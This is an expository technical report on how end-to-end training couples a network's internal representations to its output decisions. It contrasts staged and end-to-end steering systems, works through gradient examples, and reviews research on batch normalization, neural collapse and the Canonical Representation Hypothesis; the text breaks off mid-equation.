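# How representations and decisions are coupled in neural networks trained end to end

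## Representations, outputs and the loss that joins them

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input such as a photograph, computes a series of intermediate results, and turns the last of them into an output such as a label or a steering angle. Training sets the weights, and *end-to-end training* adjusts them all together to reduce one measure of error, computed from the final output. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) describes this as gradient-based learning applied to the system as a whole. This method works only if every part of the system is differentiable, which means roughly that one can calculate how a small change in any weight would change the output.

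A network's representations are its intermediate results, and in end-to-end training nobody specifies what they should contain. The same process shapes both them and the output, so the representations depend on what the network has to produce, and the output depends on them in turn. People call this mutual dependence "coupling", though they use the word for several things.

### A network as a chain of functions

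A network consists of layers, and each layer is a function from one list of numbers to another. With $x$ for the input and the layers numbered from 1 to $N$, the whole network is

$$h_i = f_i(h_{i-1}), \qquad h_0 = x.$$

The vector $h_i$ is the *representation* that layer $i$ computes for this input and passes on, and its entries are the layer's *activations*. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a second set of adjustable numbers (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry: $h_i = \sigma(W_i h_{i-1} + b_i)$. From here on, "weights" includes the biases, and $\theta_i$ stands for all the weights of layer $i$. Each layer's activations are therefore functions of the previous layer's activations, and so on back to the input. The primer *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) calls this view crucial to understanding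 training.

*Upstream* means nearer the input and *downstream* nearer the output. The *readout* is the last part of the network, which turns a representation into the output or decision. It may be one layer or several, and where it begins is partly the analyst's choice.

The *loss* is a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. If the network proposes steering command $\hat{s}$ where a human driver chose $s$, a common loss is $L = (\hat{s} - s)^2$, averaged over many images. As *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the loss depends on both the weights and the training data, but in training we treat the data as fixed and the loss as a function of the weights.

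The *gradient*, $\partial L / \partial \theta_i$, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if one increased each weight in layer $i$ slightly and held every other weight where it is. That last condition matters a good deal later on. *Gradient descent* then moves every weight a small step the other way:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \alpha \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If a weight has gradient 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. Training repeats this many times, usually with the gradient estimated from a small random batch of examples, since computing it over the whole data set is slow. The algorithm that finds all the gradients in one backward sweep through the network is backpropagation, an application of the chain rule from calculus.

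### One steering system, built two ways

Engineers have used two quite different designs for a computer that chooses a car's steering angle from the images of a forward-facing camera.

Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, built it in stages. A person drove for 12 hours in a racing video game while the software recorded screenshots along with true measurements from the game engine. On 484,815 of these images the researchers trained a network to estimate 13 quantities: the angle between the car's heading and the road, distances to lane markings, and distances to the cars ahead. The loss compared the 13 estimates with the 13 true values, and steering appeared nowhere in it. A controller written by hand then took over. Its steering rule fits on one line:

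$$\text{steering} = C \times \left(\text{angle} - \frac{\text{distance from lane centre}}{\text{road width}}\right),$$

with $C$ a coefficient that varies with driving conditions. A car pointing straight along a road 4 metres wide, half a metre off centre, gets a command of $-0.125\,C$, which turns it back toward the middle.

The controller here involves no learning, but in a *staged pipeline* it could. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) describes the general method, which is to train the upstream model on examples of the intermediate quantity, freeze it, and train the downstream model on its predictions as if they were known inputs. A pipeline is staged when each part has its own target and stays fixed once trained.

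*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an NVIDIA network trained to turn camera pixels into a steering command. The training data came from about 72 hours of recorded human driving, with no labels for lane markings or road edges. The network has nine layers: one that normalizes the image by a fixed rule, five convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image), and three fully connected layers. Its output is $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius, because $1/r$ is zero when the car drives straight, while $r$ is infinite. The loss is the mean squared difference between the network's command and the human driver's, with an adjusted target for images the team had artificially shifted or rotated.

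The designers meant the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected layers to act as the controller, but they noted that end-to-end training makes a "clean break" between the two jobs impossible. Glasmachers likewise notes that, in designed systems generally, the architecture suggests a role for each part but nothing in the training enforces it.

In the staged car, the perception network is fixed before the controller uses it, so steering errors cannot correct it. In the NVIDIA car, every steering error adjusts the network on both sides of any line drawn between perception and steering.

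A staged pipeline trains its parts separately, but the layers within each part usually learn together. Chen and colleagues' perception network, for example, is itself a deep network whose layers all learned from one loss on the 13 estimates. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, apply "end-to-end" more broadly, to any driving system whose learned structure serves the final driving behaviour, so they count DeepDriving as end-to-end. This report uses the narrower meaning, in which one loss, computed from the final output, trains all the weights. Many recent cars fall between the staged and end-to-end approaches. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), separately designed or trained components have been the predominant approach since the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge (a robot-car race organized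 by the US defence research agency), and newer "end-to-end modular" designs try to combine the benefits of modular and end-to-end systems.

### Three meanings of coupling

*Training coupling* means that the update to one part depends on the current state of the others. In the NVIDIA car, the right adjustment to an early filter depends on how the later layers currently use its output, so if those layers change, the same image and steering error call for a different adjustment. *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2016) describes a practical consequence called locking, in which a layer trained by backpropagation cannot update until every later layer has run and sent its error signal back. The staged car has no training coupling across its boundary, because the perception network's updates do not depend on the controller.

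A part of a trained network shows *fit coupling* when it works better with its own neighbours than with substitutes. To test for this in the steering case, one could train two NVIDIA-style networks from different random starting weights, then replace the first network's fully connected layers with the second's. If the first network then steers worse, its original parts were fitted specifically to each other. One possible cause is *co-adaptation*, in which features in neighbouring layers come to depend on each other because they learned together. This use of the term comes from *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), which describes co-adapted features as interacting in such a fragile or complex way that the upper layers could not relearn the interaction alone.

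Fit coupling can also arise without joint training. Suppose the staged car's perception network always places the car 20 centimetres too far to the right, and an engineer tunes the controller until the car runs down the middle of the lane. If someone later installs a perception network without this error, the car will drive 20 centimetres off centre because the controller still corrects for the old error. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues warn that a model in commercial software that uses a miscalibrated signal has probably been fitted to the miscalibration, so silently fixing the signal can do sudden harm.

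The reverse is also possible: training coupling with little or no fit coupling. For example, one could train the perception network and a learned controller together on steering error, with an additional loss that pushes the 13 intermediate numbers toward their true values. Each part's updates would depend on the other's state. But if the additional loss keeps those numbers accurate, one could still swap in any other perception network that estimates them equally well.

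*Change coupling* concerns what happens when somebody alters one part: the alteration changes what other parts receive, or what the network outputs elsewhere, on inputs the change was not aimed at. An engineer who retrains the staged car's perception network to cope with rain may find that its distance estimates on dry roads have shifted too, since the same weights compute both. Sculley and colleagues have a slogan for this, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". But the coupling has a direction. Editing the constant $C$ in the controller leaves all 13 estimates exactly as they were for any given image. (The car will take a different path and so see different images, but that is a loop through the road and not through the network.)

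This meaning is also distinct from the others. A perception network with a clear specification may have good substitutes, and so no fit coupling, but any error introduced into it still passes directly to the steering. Suppose instead that a network has shared early layers and two readouts, one for day and one for night, all trained together. The night readout and the shared layers had training coupling throughout, but after training, rewriting the night readout completely would not change how the car steers by day.

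Retraining the downstream model does not always undo the damage from an upstream change. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a "self-defeating improvement" as an update that makes an upstream model better on its own test but makes a downstream model worse, even after the downstream model is retrained on the new inputs. One cause it identifies is a mismatch between the two models' losses. The staged steering car could easily have this problem, because its perception loss counts errors on all 13 estimates, while the steering rule uses only the heading angle and the car's position on the road. A new perception network that estimates the distance to other cars much better and the heading slightly worse could reduce the perception loss and still make the car steer worse.

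### What "structural" means

A coupling is *structural* if it follows from applying one loss to a chain of differentiable parts, whatever the data, network size or architecture. If it depends on such choices, a different network trained by the same method might not have it.

Because the claim uses the word "whatever", one clear counterexample would defeat it. For fit coupling, a counterexample would be two networks, each trained end to end on one final loss, whose parts work just as well after being swapped. For change coupling, it would be a network trained the same way in which one part can be altered without disturbing anything else. The car with two readouts suggests that the architecture can make this possible, at least for some parts and some alterations. Because a network can have one of the three kinds of coupling without the others, one kind could turn out to be structural while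 another does not.

Some findings look like counterexamples to the claim that joint training always produces fit coupling, but are compatible with it. The controller that compensates for a faulty perception network shows that fit coupling also has other sources. If a coupling disappears when engineers add a second loss halfway up the network, the claim still stands because they have changed the training method. That result would be evidence that the coupling can be avoided, and the drawbacks of avoiding it would then need to be examined.

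A coupling might be present in every network trained end to end but be too weak in some of them to matter. In that case, the networks' structure would guarantee that the coupling exists but not how strong it is, and an engineer would mostly want to know its strength.

### Stop-gradients, fine-tuning, probes and modules

A *stop-gradient* is an operation that passes activations forward unchanged but blocks the error signal from passing backward. The documentation for JAX, a numerical computing library, describes its version as the identity function, with the result treated as a constant in differentiation. Inserting a stop-gradient between the convolutional and fully connected layers of the NVIDIA car doesn't change the steering command it computes. The fully connected layers still learn, but the convolutional layers get no signal from the steering loss and won't change unless they have a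 loss of their own. Training each layer or block on its own loss, with stop-gradients in between, is called *local learning*. *Learning without Global Backpropagation via Synergistic Information Distillation* (2025) proposes a scheme of this type, in which each module's loss adjusts that module and a shared feature extractor, but not the module before it.

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained network further, often on new data or for a new purpose, while allowing some or all of its weights to change. It can turn a staged pipeline into an end-to-end system. Niculae and colleagues mention using a downstream signal to fine-tune the upstream model as a remedy for errors that a frozen upstream model would pass on. The staged car allows this in part because, for a given choice of lane, its steering rule is differentiable, so a steering loss could send gradients through the rule and into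 the perception network. But any combination of numbers that yields the right command would satisfy the steering loss equally well, so the number labelled "distance from lane centre" need not remain a distance.

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier fitted to a frozen representation to test what can be read from it. A researcher might record fifth-layer activations from the NVIDIA car's network on a few thousand images, label each image by whether it contains a lane marking on the left, and fit the classifier to predict the label from the activations. High accuracy would show that the layer contains this information in an easily readable form, but not that the steering command depends on it.

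Finally, a *module* is a part with a definable function that one can study, replace or change with little effect on the rest. Engineers often use the word for any block in a diagram, but some blocks don't meet this stricter definition. Wu and colleagues observe that learned models rarely behave like the modules of traditional software, which they attribute to the lack of an explicit specification of what the models are supposed to do.

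### Reading, repairing and restricting a network

To find out why the staged car turned left, one can look at 13 named numbers. The NVIDIA car has no such list, so its builders had to devise a way to find out what it relied on. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, wrote that they wanted to improve the system and to create trust that it attends to the essential cues for safe steering. How much such a method can explain depends on how representations and decisions are coupled. If a layer's activations make sense only in terms of what later layers do with them, studying that layer alone will leave out part of the explanation.

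*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) credits the modular driving stack with simpler debugging, targeted improvements and components that engineers can replace independently. All three depend on weak fit coupling and weak change coupling. Where these couplings are strong, engineers who repair one fault must test the whole car again, including on roads unrelated to the fault.

Restriction is harder still, because it requires showing that something does not happen. Suppose a regulator demands that a car's steering within its lane not depend on the vehicle in front, so that the car will not follow another driver off the road. In the staged car, an engineer can read the steering rule and confirm that it does not use the distance to other vehicles. This is not a complete guarantee, since a vehicle in view might still distort the perception network's estimate of the heading angle. The end-to-end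 car has no such rule to read, so the engineer would have to find whatever in the network responds to other vehicles, remove its influence on the steering, and check that the car can still detect the road.

If the couplings that hinder this work are structural, people who want separable parts will have to stop training on a single final loss or add something to it. They can keep training this way if the couplings depend on architecture and data, but will need to choose a different architecture or different data.

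## How one loss ties the layers together during training

During training, the update to each layer depends on the current state of the others. This follows from the chain rule, but the chain rule doesn't establish how large the dependence is, and its size varies a great deal from one network to another.

### The gradient of a middle layer

Take a layer $i$ somewhere in the middle of a network. Write $a_i = W_i h_{i-1} + b_i$ for its values before the nonlinearity and $\hat{y}$ for the network's final output. The weights $W_i$ can affect the loss only by changing $a_i$, which changes $\hat{y}$, which changes $L$. The chain rule multiplies these effects together, and for one training example the gradient is

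$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = J_i^{\top}\, e\, h_{i-1}^{\top}, \qquad e = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}}, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial a_i}.$$

Here $e$ is the error at the output. For the steering loss $(\hat{s}-s)^2$ it is $2(\hat{s}-s)$, which is zero when the command is right and grows in magnitude as the command gets further off. The matrix $J_i$ is the *downstream Jacobian*, which gives the rate at which each entry of the output changes with each entry of $a_i$. The last factor, $h_{i-1}$, is the activation from upstream.

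The Jacobian is itself a product:

$$J_i = D_N W_N\, D_{N-1} W_{N-1} \cdots D_{i+1} W_{i+1}\, D_i,$$

where $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of the nonlinearity at each unit of layer $k$. Every weight matrix downstream of layer $i$ appears in it, which is why the right adjustment to an early filter in the NVIDIA car depends on the later layers. Suppose the filter responds to the left lane marking, and the car should have steered further right. If the later layers currently turn the wheel right when the filter is active, the update strengthens the filter's response. If they use the filter the other way round, the update weakens it, and if they ignore the filter, it doesn't change at all.

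The update to layer $i$ depends on every earlier layer through the upstream activation. When a unit in layer $i-1$ outputs zero for an image, the weights leading out of that unit get no update from that image, however large the error. The update also depends on the whole network through the output error, because every weight affects $\hat{y}$. Once other layers have removed the error on an example, that example no longer updates layer $i$, even if the layer's features are poor.

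The first and last layers have slightly simpler gradients, because the first layer's input is the data, which training does not change, and the last layer has no weight matrices after it. But both still share the error $e$ with every other layer. A stop-gradient just after layer $i$ removes both $J_i$ and $e$ from that layer's gradient.

*GRACE* (2026), a method for choosing training examples for language models, relies on the same factorization. It splits the gradient for all the weights below the final representation into an error signal from the output and the Jacobian that carries this signal to the weights.

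### Two weights in a row

Each weight's gradient measures the effect of changing that weight while the others stay fixed, but training changes them all at once. The smallest network that shows the difference has two weights and no nonlinearity, with output $\hat{y} = w_2 w_1 x$. In this example, the input $x$ and the target are both 1, both weights start at 0.5, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y}-1)^2$.

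The output starts at 0.25, so the error is $-0.75$. The gradient for $w_1$ is the error times the downstream weight $w_2$ times the input, or $-0.75 \times 0.5 \times 1 = -0.375$. The gradient for $w_2$ is the error times its input $w_1 x$, which is also $-0.375$. With a step size of 1, each weight rises to 0.875.

| Weights updated | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | – |
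| First only | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.1875 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.4375 | 0.1875 |
| Both | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.766 | 0.516 |

The two separate gains add up to 0.375, but the output rises by 0.516. With $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ for the changes in the weights, the total change is

$$w_2\delta_1 + w_1\delta_2 + \delta_1\delta_2,$$

and the last term, $0.375^2 \approx 0.141$, accounts for the difference. Neither gradient includes it, because each one treats the other weight as constant. Meanwhile the second weight's input has gone from 0.5 to 0.875, a rise of 75%, so it took its step on the basis of an input that no longer exists.

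The interaction helps here because the output was too low and the extra 0.141 brings it nearer the target. With a step size of 2, the interaction hurts. Each weight moves to 1.25, and the separate gains alone would bring the output to exactly 1, but the interaction adds 0.5625 and the output overshoots to 1.5625.

The number of these terms grows quickly with depth. With $n$ weights in a row, the new output is the product of all the $(w_k + \delta_k)$, which expands into one term for every subset of the weights. Ten weights give ten terms containing a single change and 1,013 terms containing two or more. If three weights start at 0.5 and take a step of size 1 toward the same target, the output rises by 0.246. A third of that rise comes from interactions, compared with 27% for two weights. Interactions can also be large when each change is small. If each of 100 weights in a row grows by 1%,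 the separate effects add up to a 100% rise in the output, but the actual rise is 170%.

### Internal covariate shift

In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) thought that this constant movement of each layer's input was slowing the training of deep networks. They called it *internal covariate shift* and defined it as the change in the distribution of a network's activations caused by the change in its weights during training. Statisticians already used "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs to a whole learning system, as when a classifier trained on summer photographs is used in winter.

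To extend the idea to layers, they wrote a network as $F_2(F_1(u, \Theta_1), \Theta_2)$, with $u$ the input and $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$ the weights of the lower and upper parts. A gradient step on $\Theta_2$ is exactly the step $F_2$ would take as a separate network trained on the lower part's output. A separate network learns better if its data keep the same distribution, so they reasoned that the upper part should too. They also worried about sigmoid units, whose slope is close to zero for large positive or negative inputs. Changes in the lower layers could push many units into that flat region, where $D_k$ is nearly zero and hardly any error signal gets through.

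Ioffe and Szegedy's remedy, batch normalization (BatchNorm), takes each activation, subtracts its mean over the current batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. The network then multiplies the result by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds another, $\beta$, so that it can restore the original scale if that works better. The gradient has to take the normalization into account. If it doesn't, a step that raises a bias has no effect, because subtracting the mean cancels the increase, and the bias can keep growing indefinitely while the loss stays the same. They saw models blow up this way in early experiments.

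With BatchNorm, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Most people accepted both the method and the explanation that it worked by reducing internal covariate shift. *Normalization Propagation* (2016), for example, proposed a way to solve that problem without batch statistics.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation that BatchNorm helps training by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. They trained VGG networks, a standard convolutional design, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In some networks, they added random noise after every BatchNorm layer and changed the noise's mean and variance at every training step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without BatchNorm, but the noisy networks trained almost as well as those with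 ordinary BatchNorm and much better than those with none. The same noise stopped a network without BatchNorm from training at all.

The team also measured the shift through its effect on the gradients, in case the distribution of activations is the wrong thing to measure. They computed a layer's gradient $G$, let all the preceding layers take their step, and computed the gradient again on the same batch to get $G'$. The difference between $G$ and $G'$ directly measures the upstream half of training coupling. It leaves out the downstream half because the later layers are not updated. For $w_2$ in the example above, $G$ is $-0.375$ and $G'$ is about $-0.492$. The error has shrunk by a quarter while the input has grown by three quarters, so the gradient is 31% larger in magnitude.

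By this measure, BatchNorm often made the shift worse. The difference was clearest in a 25-layer network without nonlinearities. $G$ and $G'$ were nearly the same throughout training in the version without BatchNorm but almost uncorrelated in the version with it, even though the BatchNorm version trained far better.

I take this as good evidence against the 2015 explanation, but not against the coupling itself. Santurkar and colleagues measured the coupling to make their case, and they found plenty of it in the networks that trained best. This undermines the assumption that more coupling means slower learning.

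They attributed BatchNorm's benefit to smoothness instead. With BatchNorm, the loss and its gradient change more gradually as the weights move, so the gradient remains a good guide over a longer step. They found the gradient nearly a hundred times more predictable along its own direction than in networks without BatchNorm, especially early in training. This can be true even though $G$ and $G'$ were almost uncorrelated, because the smoothness test moves along the gradient, while the shift test updates only the earlier layers. Other ways of normalizing activations also smoothed the loss and trained about as well as BatchNorm, though they left the layers' inputs less stable than no normalization did.

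Later work has mostly dropped covariate shift as an explanation without agreeing on a replacement. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that part of the benefit comes from letting training adjust the length and direction of a weight vector separately. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, gives a proof of the smoothing effect, but only in certain cases, such as when $\gamma$ is smaller than the standard deviation of the batch. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes work on residual networks, whose layers have shortcuts around them. According to that work, BatchNorm smooths the loss by making the network favor its shorter paths early in training, so most of the blocks initially contribute little.

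### Neural collapse

Joint training also leaves a pattern in the finished network. The clearest case is *neural collapse*, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It concerns the last hidden layer of a classifier trained until it fits its training data almost perfectly. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, define it as follows, for a readout with no bias:

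- All the examples of a class $c$ have the same representation, $\mu_c$.
- The representations of different classes are at right angles to each other and have equal length.
- The readout's weights line up with the class representations, so that $W^{\top}W = \sum_c \mu_c\mu_c^{\top}$.

These properties imply a fourth, that the network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean. In a fully collapsed classifier of cats, dogs and lorries, every training photograph of a cat produces the same vector, whatever the breed or background. The representation retains only the information the readout needs for this set of labels.

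Full collapse requires a classification task and, as a rule, some regularization, but a weaker version is much more common. Imani, Hu and White (2021), in *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, put a layer's activations into a matrix with one row per training example and computed its singular vectors $u_i$, which are patterns across the examples, ranked by strength $\sigma_i$. They then asked how much of the vector of labels $y$ lies along the strong patterns:

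$$\text{Alignment}(\tau) = \sum_{i:\,\sigma_i \ge \tau} (u_i^{\top} y)^2.$$

If this sum stays high as the threshold $\tau$ rises, the strongest patterns in the representation are the ones that predict the labels. Training increased alignment in networks of various depths and widths, with several optimizers and activation functions. Alignment was higher in layers nearer the output.

The most telling experiment trained a network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, so the images had no real connection to the targets. After training, the last hidden layer was still aligned with the shuffled labels. That alignment could not have come from the data, so it must have come from the loss. Supervised learning does not automatically produce such alignment, however. In a separate comparison, a network of radial basis units, which respond to an input's distance from a learned centre, also learned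 from the labels but ended up with notably less alignment.

### The Canonical Representation Hypothesis

Ziyin and colleagues propose that neural collapse is one case of a more general pattern, which they call the *Canonical Representation Hypothesis*. It concerns any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, $h_{\text{out}} = W h_{\text{in}}$. Let the error signals $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ be the negative gradients of the loss with respect to $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$.

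On each side of the layer one can compute a matrix $H = \mathbb{E}[hh^{\top}]$, averaged over the training examples, which records the directions in which the activations are large. A second matrix, $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$, records the directions in which a small change would affect the loss most. The weights supply a third, $W^{\top}W$ on the input side and $WW^{\top}$ on the output side, which records the directions that the layer amplifies. According to the hypothesis, training makes the three matrices on each side proportional to one another, which gives six relations:

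| Relation | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and gradient | $H_{\text{in}} \propto G_{\text{in}}$ | $H_{\text{out}} \propto G_{\text{out}}$ |
| Representation and weights | $H_{\text{in}} \propto W^{\top}W$ | $H_{\text{out}} \propto WW^{\top}$ |
| Gradient and weights | $G_{\text{in}} \propto W^{\top}W$ | $G_{\text{out}} \propto WW^{\top}$ |

The relation in the first row matters most for how representations and decisions are coupled. Where it holds, activations are largest in the directions that most affect the loss, and directions that don't affect the loss disappear from the representation.

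The proof depends on a balance between two forces. One is *weight decay*, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The other is gradient noise, which arises because each step uses a random sample of the data and so pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. With step size $\alpha$ and weight decay $\lambda$, one example changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = \alpha\,(g_{\text{out}} h_{\text{in}}^{\top} - \lambda W).$$

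The product $g_{\text{out}} h_{\text{in}}^{\top}$ is the gradient derived above, with the Jacobian and the output error combined into $g_{\text{out}}$. Suppose training has settled, so that the average change is zero. Then $\mathbb{E}[g_{\text{out}} h_{\text{in}}^{\top}] = \lambda W$, and multiplying by $W^{\top}$ on the right gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g_{\text{out}} h_{\text{out}}^{\top}] = \lambda WW^{\top}.$$

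Suppose also that $WW^{\top}$ has stopped changing on average. Noise tends to make it grow, and the growth has to cancel against the decay. Writing $z$ for the average of $\lVert h_{\text{in}} \rVert^2$, this works out to $z\,G_{\text{out}} = \lambda^2 WW^{\top}$, which is the gradient–weight relation on the output side. Finally, the representation itself has to stop changing:

$$0 = \underbrace{z\left(\mathbb{E}[g_{\text{out}} h_{\text{out}}^{\top}] + \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{out}} g_{\text{out}}^{\top}]\right)}_{\text{learning}} - \underbrace{2\lambda H_{\text{out}}}_{\text{weight decay}} + \underbrace{\alpha z^2 G_{\text{out}}}_{\text{noise}}.$$

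The learning and noise terms are multiples of $WW^{\top}$ by the two earlier results, so $H_{\text{out}}$ must be one too. A similar argument applies to the input side.

The hypothesis could apply widely because this argument doesn't depend on the form of the loss or on the rest of the network. It does assume that $\lVert h_{\text{in}} \rVert^2$ and $\lVert g_{\text{out}} \rVert^2$ are about the same for every example, and that training uses weight decay and has reached a steady state.

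If all six relations hold exactly, the layer only rotates the representation within the directions that matter, and the representation has already lost everything outside those directions. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to neural collapse for a classifier that fits its data perfectly and whose output errors are uncorrelated and equally large in all directions.

### Where the alignment breaks

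The steady state is hard to reach. The proof requires both the average update and the average of $\Delta W \Delta W^{\top}$ to be zero. The diagonal entries of the second average are averages of squares, so they are zero only if every update is zero. Training on small random batches rarely gets there, because different batches keep pushing the weights in different directions. Ziyin and colleagues consider this a primary reason for the hypothesis to fail. They expect the failure to be worse in early layers, where the updates point in more directions.

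Weak weight decay is another obstacle. The result $z\,G_{\text{out}} = \lambda^2 WW^{\top}$ contains $\lambda^2$, which is $10^{-8}$ when $\lambda$ is $10^{-4}$, and gradient descent may take impractically long to reach a solution with such a disparity. The relations between $H_{\text{out}}$ and $WW^{\top}$ and between $G_{\text{in}}$ and $W^{\top}W$ have no such tiny factor, so they should still hold when weight decay is small.

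When only some of the relations hold, the theory predicts power laws instead of simple proportions. In a test on a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters, trained on web text, the strength of the first layer's activations in a given direction grew as the cube of the strength of the gradient, so a direction with twice the gradient had eight times the activation. In the second layer it grew as the square, and in the later layers the two were proportional.

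Their other experiments also showed good alignment in later layers and weaker alignment in earlier ones. They measured alignment as the correlation between the entries of two matrices, where 1 is a perfect match. In ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, all six relations scored above 0.7 in the last two layers quite early in training and kept rising. When they trained the same architecture without labels, the representation–gradient relation held well in the fully connected layers but less well in the convolutional ones. In small fully connected networks, stronger weight decay always improved alignment, while larger batches improved it in later layers and reduced it in earlier ones.

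One of their plots is also evidence against their assumption that an activation vector's norm is independent of its direction. If the assumption held, the points comparing activations with gradients should fall on a single branch, but they fell on three.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work has tested parts of the hypothesis, though none of the studies below tests all six relations together. The closest is by Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, who compared the gradient–weight relation on the input side with a rival formula:

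$$W^{\top}W = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[g_{\text{in}} h_{\text{in}}^{\top}].$$

This formula is the first step of the proof above, multiplied by $W^{\top}$ on the left. It requires only that the average update be zero, with no condition on the noise. In five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, it generally matched the final weights better than the gradient–weight relation did, which suggests that a formula fits better when it assumes less about the steady state. But it needs some weight decay, and its correlation with the weights was poor for most of training, then rose sharply to near-perfect at the end.

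The same team showed that the *neural feature ansatz* can fail on an unusual data set. The ansatz is closely related to the gradient–weight relation but uses the gradient of the network's output instead of the gradient of the loss. Nearly every example in the team's data set is the same input, so that input dominates the average gradient, but the weights also have to fit the rare examples. The similarity between the weights and the matrix predicted by the ansatz was below 0.068, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.994 for the team's own formula.

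Later work gives more support to the role of weight decay. *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (2025) compares the updates in ordinary training with those of a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. The updates resembled the Hebbian ones more as weight decay increased, in both transformers and simpler networks. This happened even under direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to each layer through fixed random matrices instead of the downstream weights. So at least this kind of alignment doesn't require the true downstream Jacobian.

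In the theory presented in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), a balance of gradients leads separately trained networks to the same representation, up to changes of basis that leave the output unchanged, but a balance of weights produced by weight decay does not. So although weight decay aligns the parts of one network with each other, it may do nothing to make them match the parts of another network.

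Two papers bear on the hypothesis less directly. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) compares real gradients in language models with directions derived from the activations, and argues that training preferentially reinforces a small set of dominant directions, an idea similar to the representation–gradient relation. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines whether the weight matrices of neighbouring layers align, as theories of simple linear networks often assume. In larger networks, a weak alignment appeared shortly after training began and then faded. This finding is compatible with the hypothesis, which concerns quantities within one layer, but it suggests that layers trained together need not end up visibly matched.

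### The product form and the size of the effect

Only the product form of the gradient is structural, because it follows from the chain rule alone. In the two-weight network, the gradient for $w_1$ is $(w_2w_1 - 1)\,w_2$, and it depends on $w_2$ whatever the data or step size, unless the input is always zero.

Training on one loss is guaranteed to couple layers that feed into one another, but not every pair of parts. For example, two subnetworks with no connections between them might produce a steering command and a speed. If the loss is the sum of the two squared errors, neither subnetwork's gradient depends on the other subnetwork. If their outputs are instead added to make a single command, they share an error, so each gradient depends on both subnetworks.

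The chain rule doesn't determine the size of the effect, which depends on choices such as step size and architecture. In the two-weight example, the separate gains shrink in proportion to the step, while the interaction shrinks with the square of the step, so cutting the step from 1 to 0.1 reduces the interaction's share of the total gain from 27% to under 4%. In Santurkar and colleagues' 25-layer network, adding BatchNorm increased the measured shift from almost nothing to almost complete.

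*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu and Kakade, 2025) offers some evidence on how much interactions between layers matter in training language models. Abreu and Kakade trained transformers of up to 150 million parameters with a Gauss-Newton method, which uses an estimate of the loss's curvature to choose better steps than the gradient alone would suggest. The full version, which accounts for how a change in one layer alters the best change in another, needed 5.4 times fewer training iterations than strong existing optimizers. A second version ignored all curvature information that crosses between layers and did nearly as well. The layers in that version are still coupled, because each one receives a gradient that has passed through the rest of the network. But at this scale, also accounting for how the other layers will change did little more to speed up training.

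## Three views of the coupling

Researchers disagree about whether the coupling that joint training creates is good, and about how much of it a designer has to accept. Some think it makes a representation useful for the network's final decision (the *service view*). Others think it ties together parts that should stay separate (the *entanglement view*). Still others think designers can set its strength (the *design view*). Some of the evidence supports more than one view.

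### The service view

The argument for joint training has three premises:

1. Once an upstream part discards information, no downstream part can recover it.
2. Every upstream part discards or distorts something, and its own loss determines what.
3. A loss that ignores the decision will sometimes protect information the decision doesn't need at the expense of information it does.

The conclusion is that the error in the final decision should help to train the upstream part.

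The first premise is a theorem, the *data processing inequality*. Write $I(Y;h)$ for the *mutual information* between the correct output $Y$ and a representation $h$, which is the average number of bits by which knowing $h$ reduces one's uncertainty about $Y$. Each layer receives only what the previous layer computes. So, as Tishby and Zaslavsky point out in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015), for any layer $i$ downstream of layer $j$,

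$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;h_j) \ge I(Y;h_i) \ge I(Y;\hat{Y}),$$

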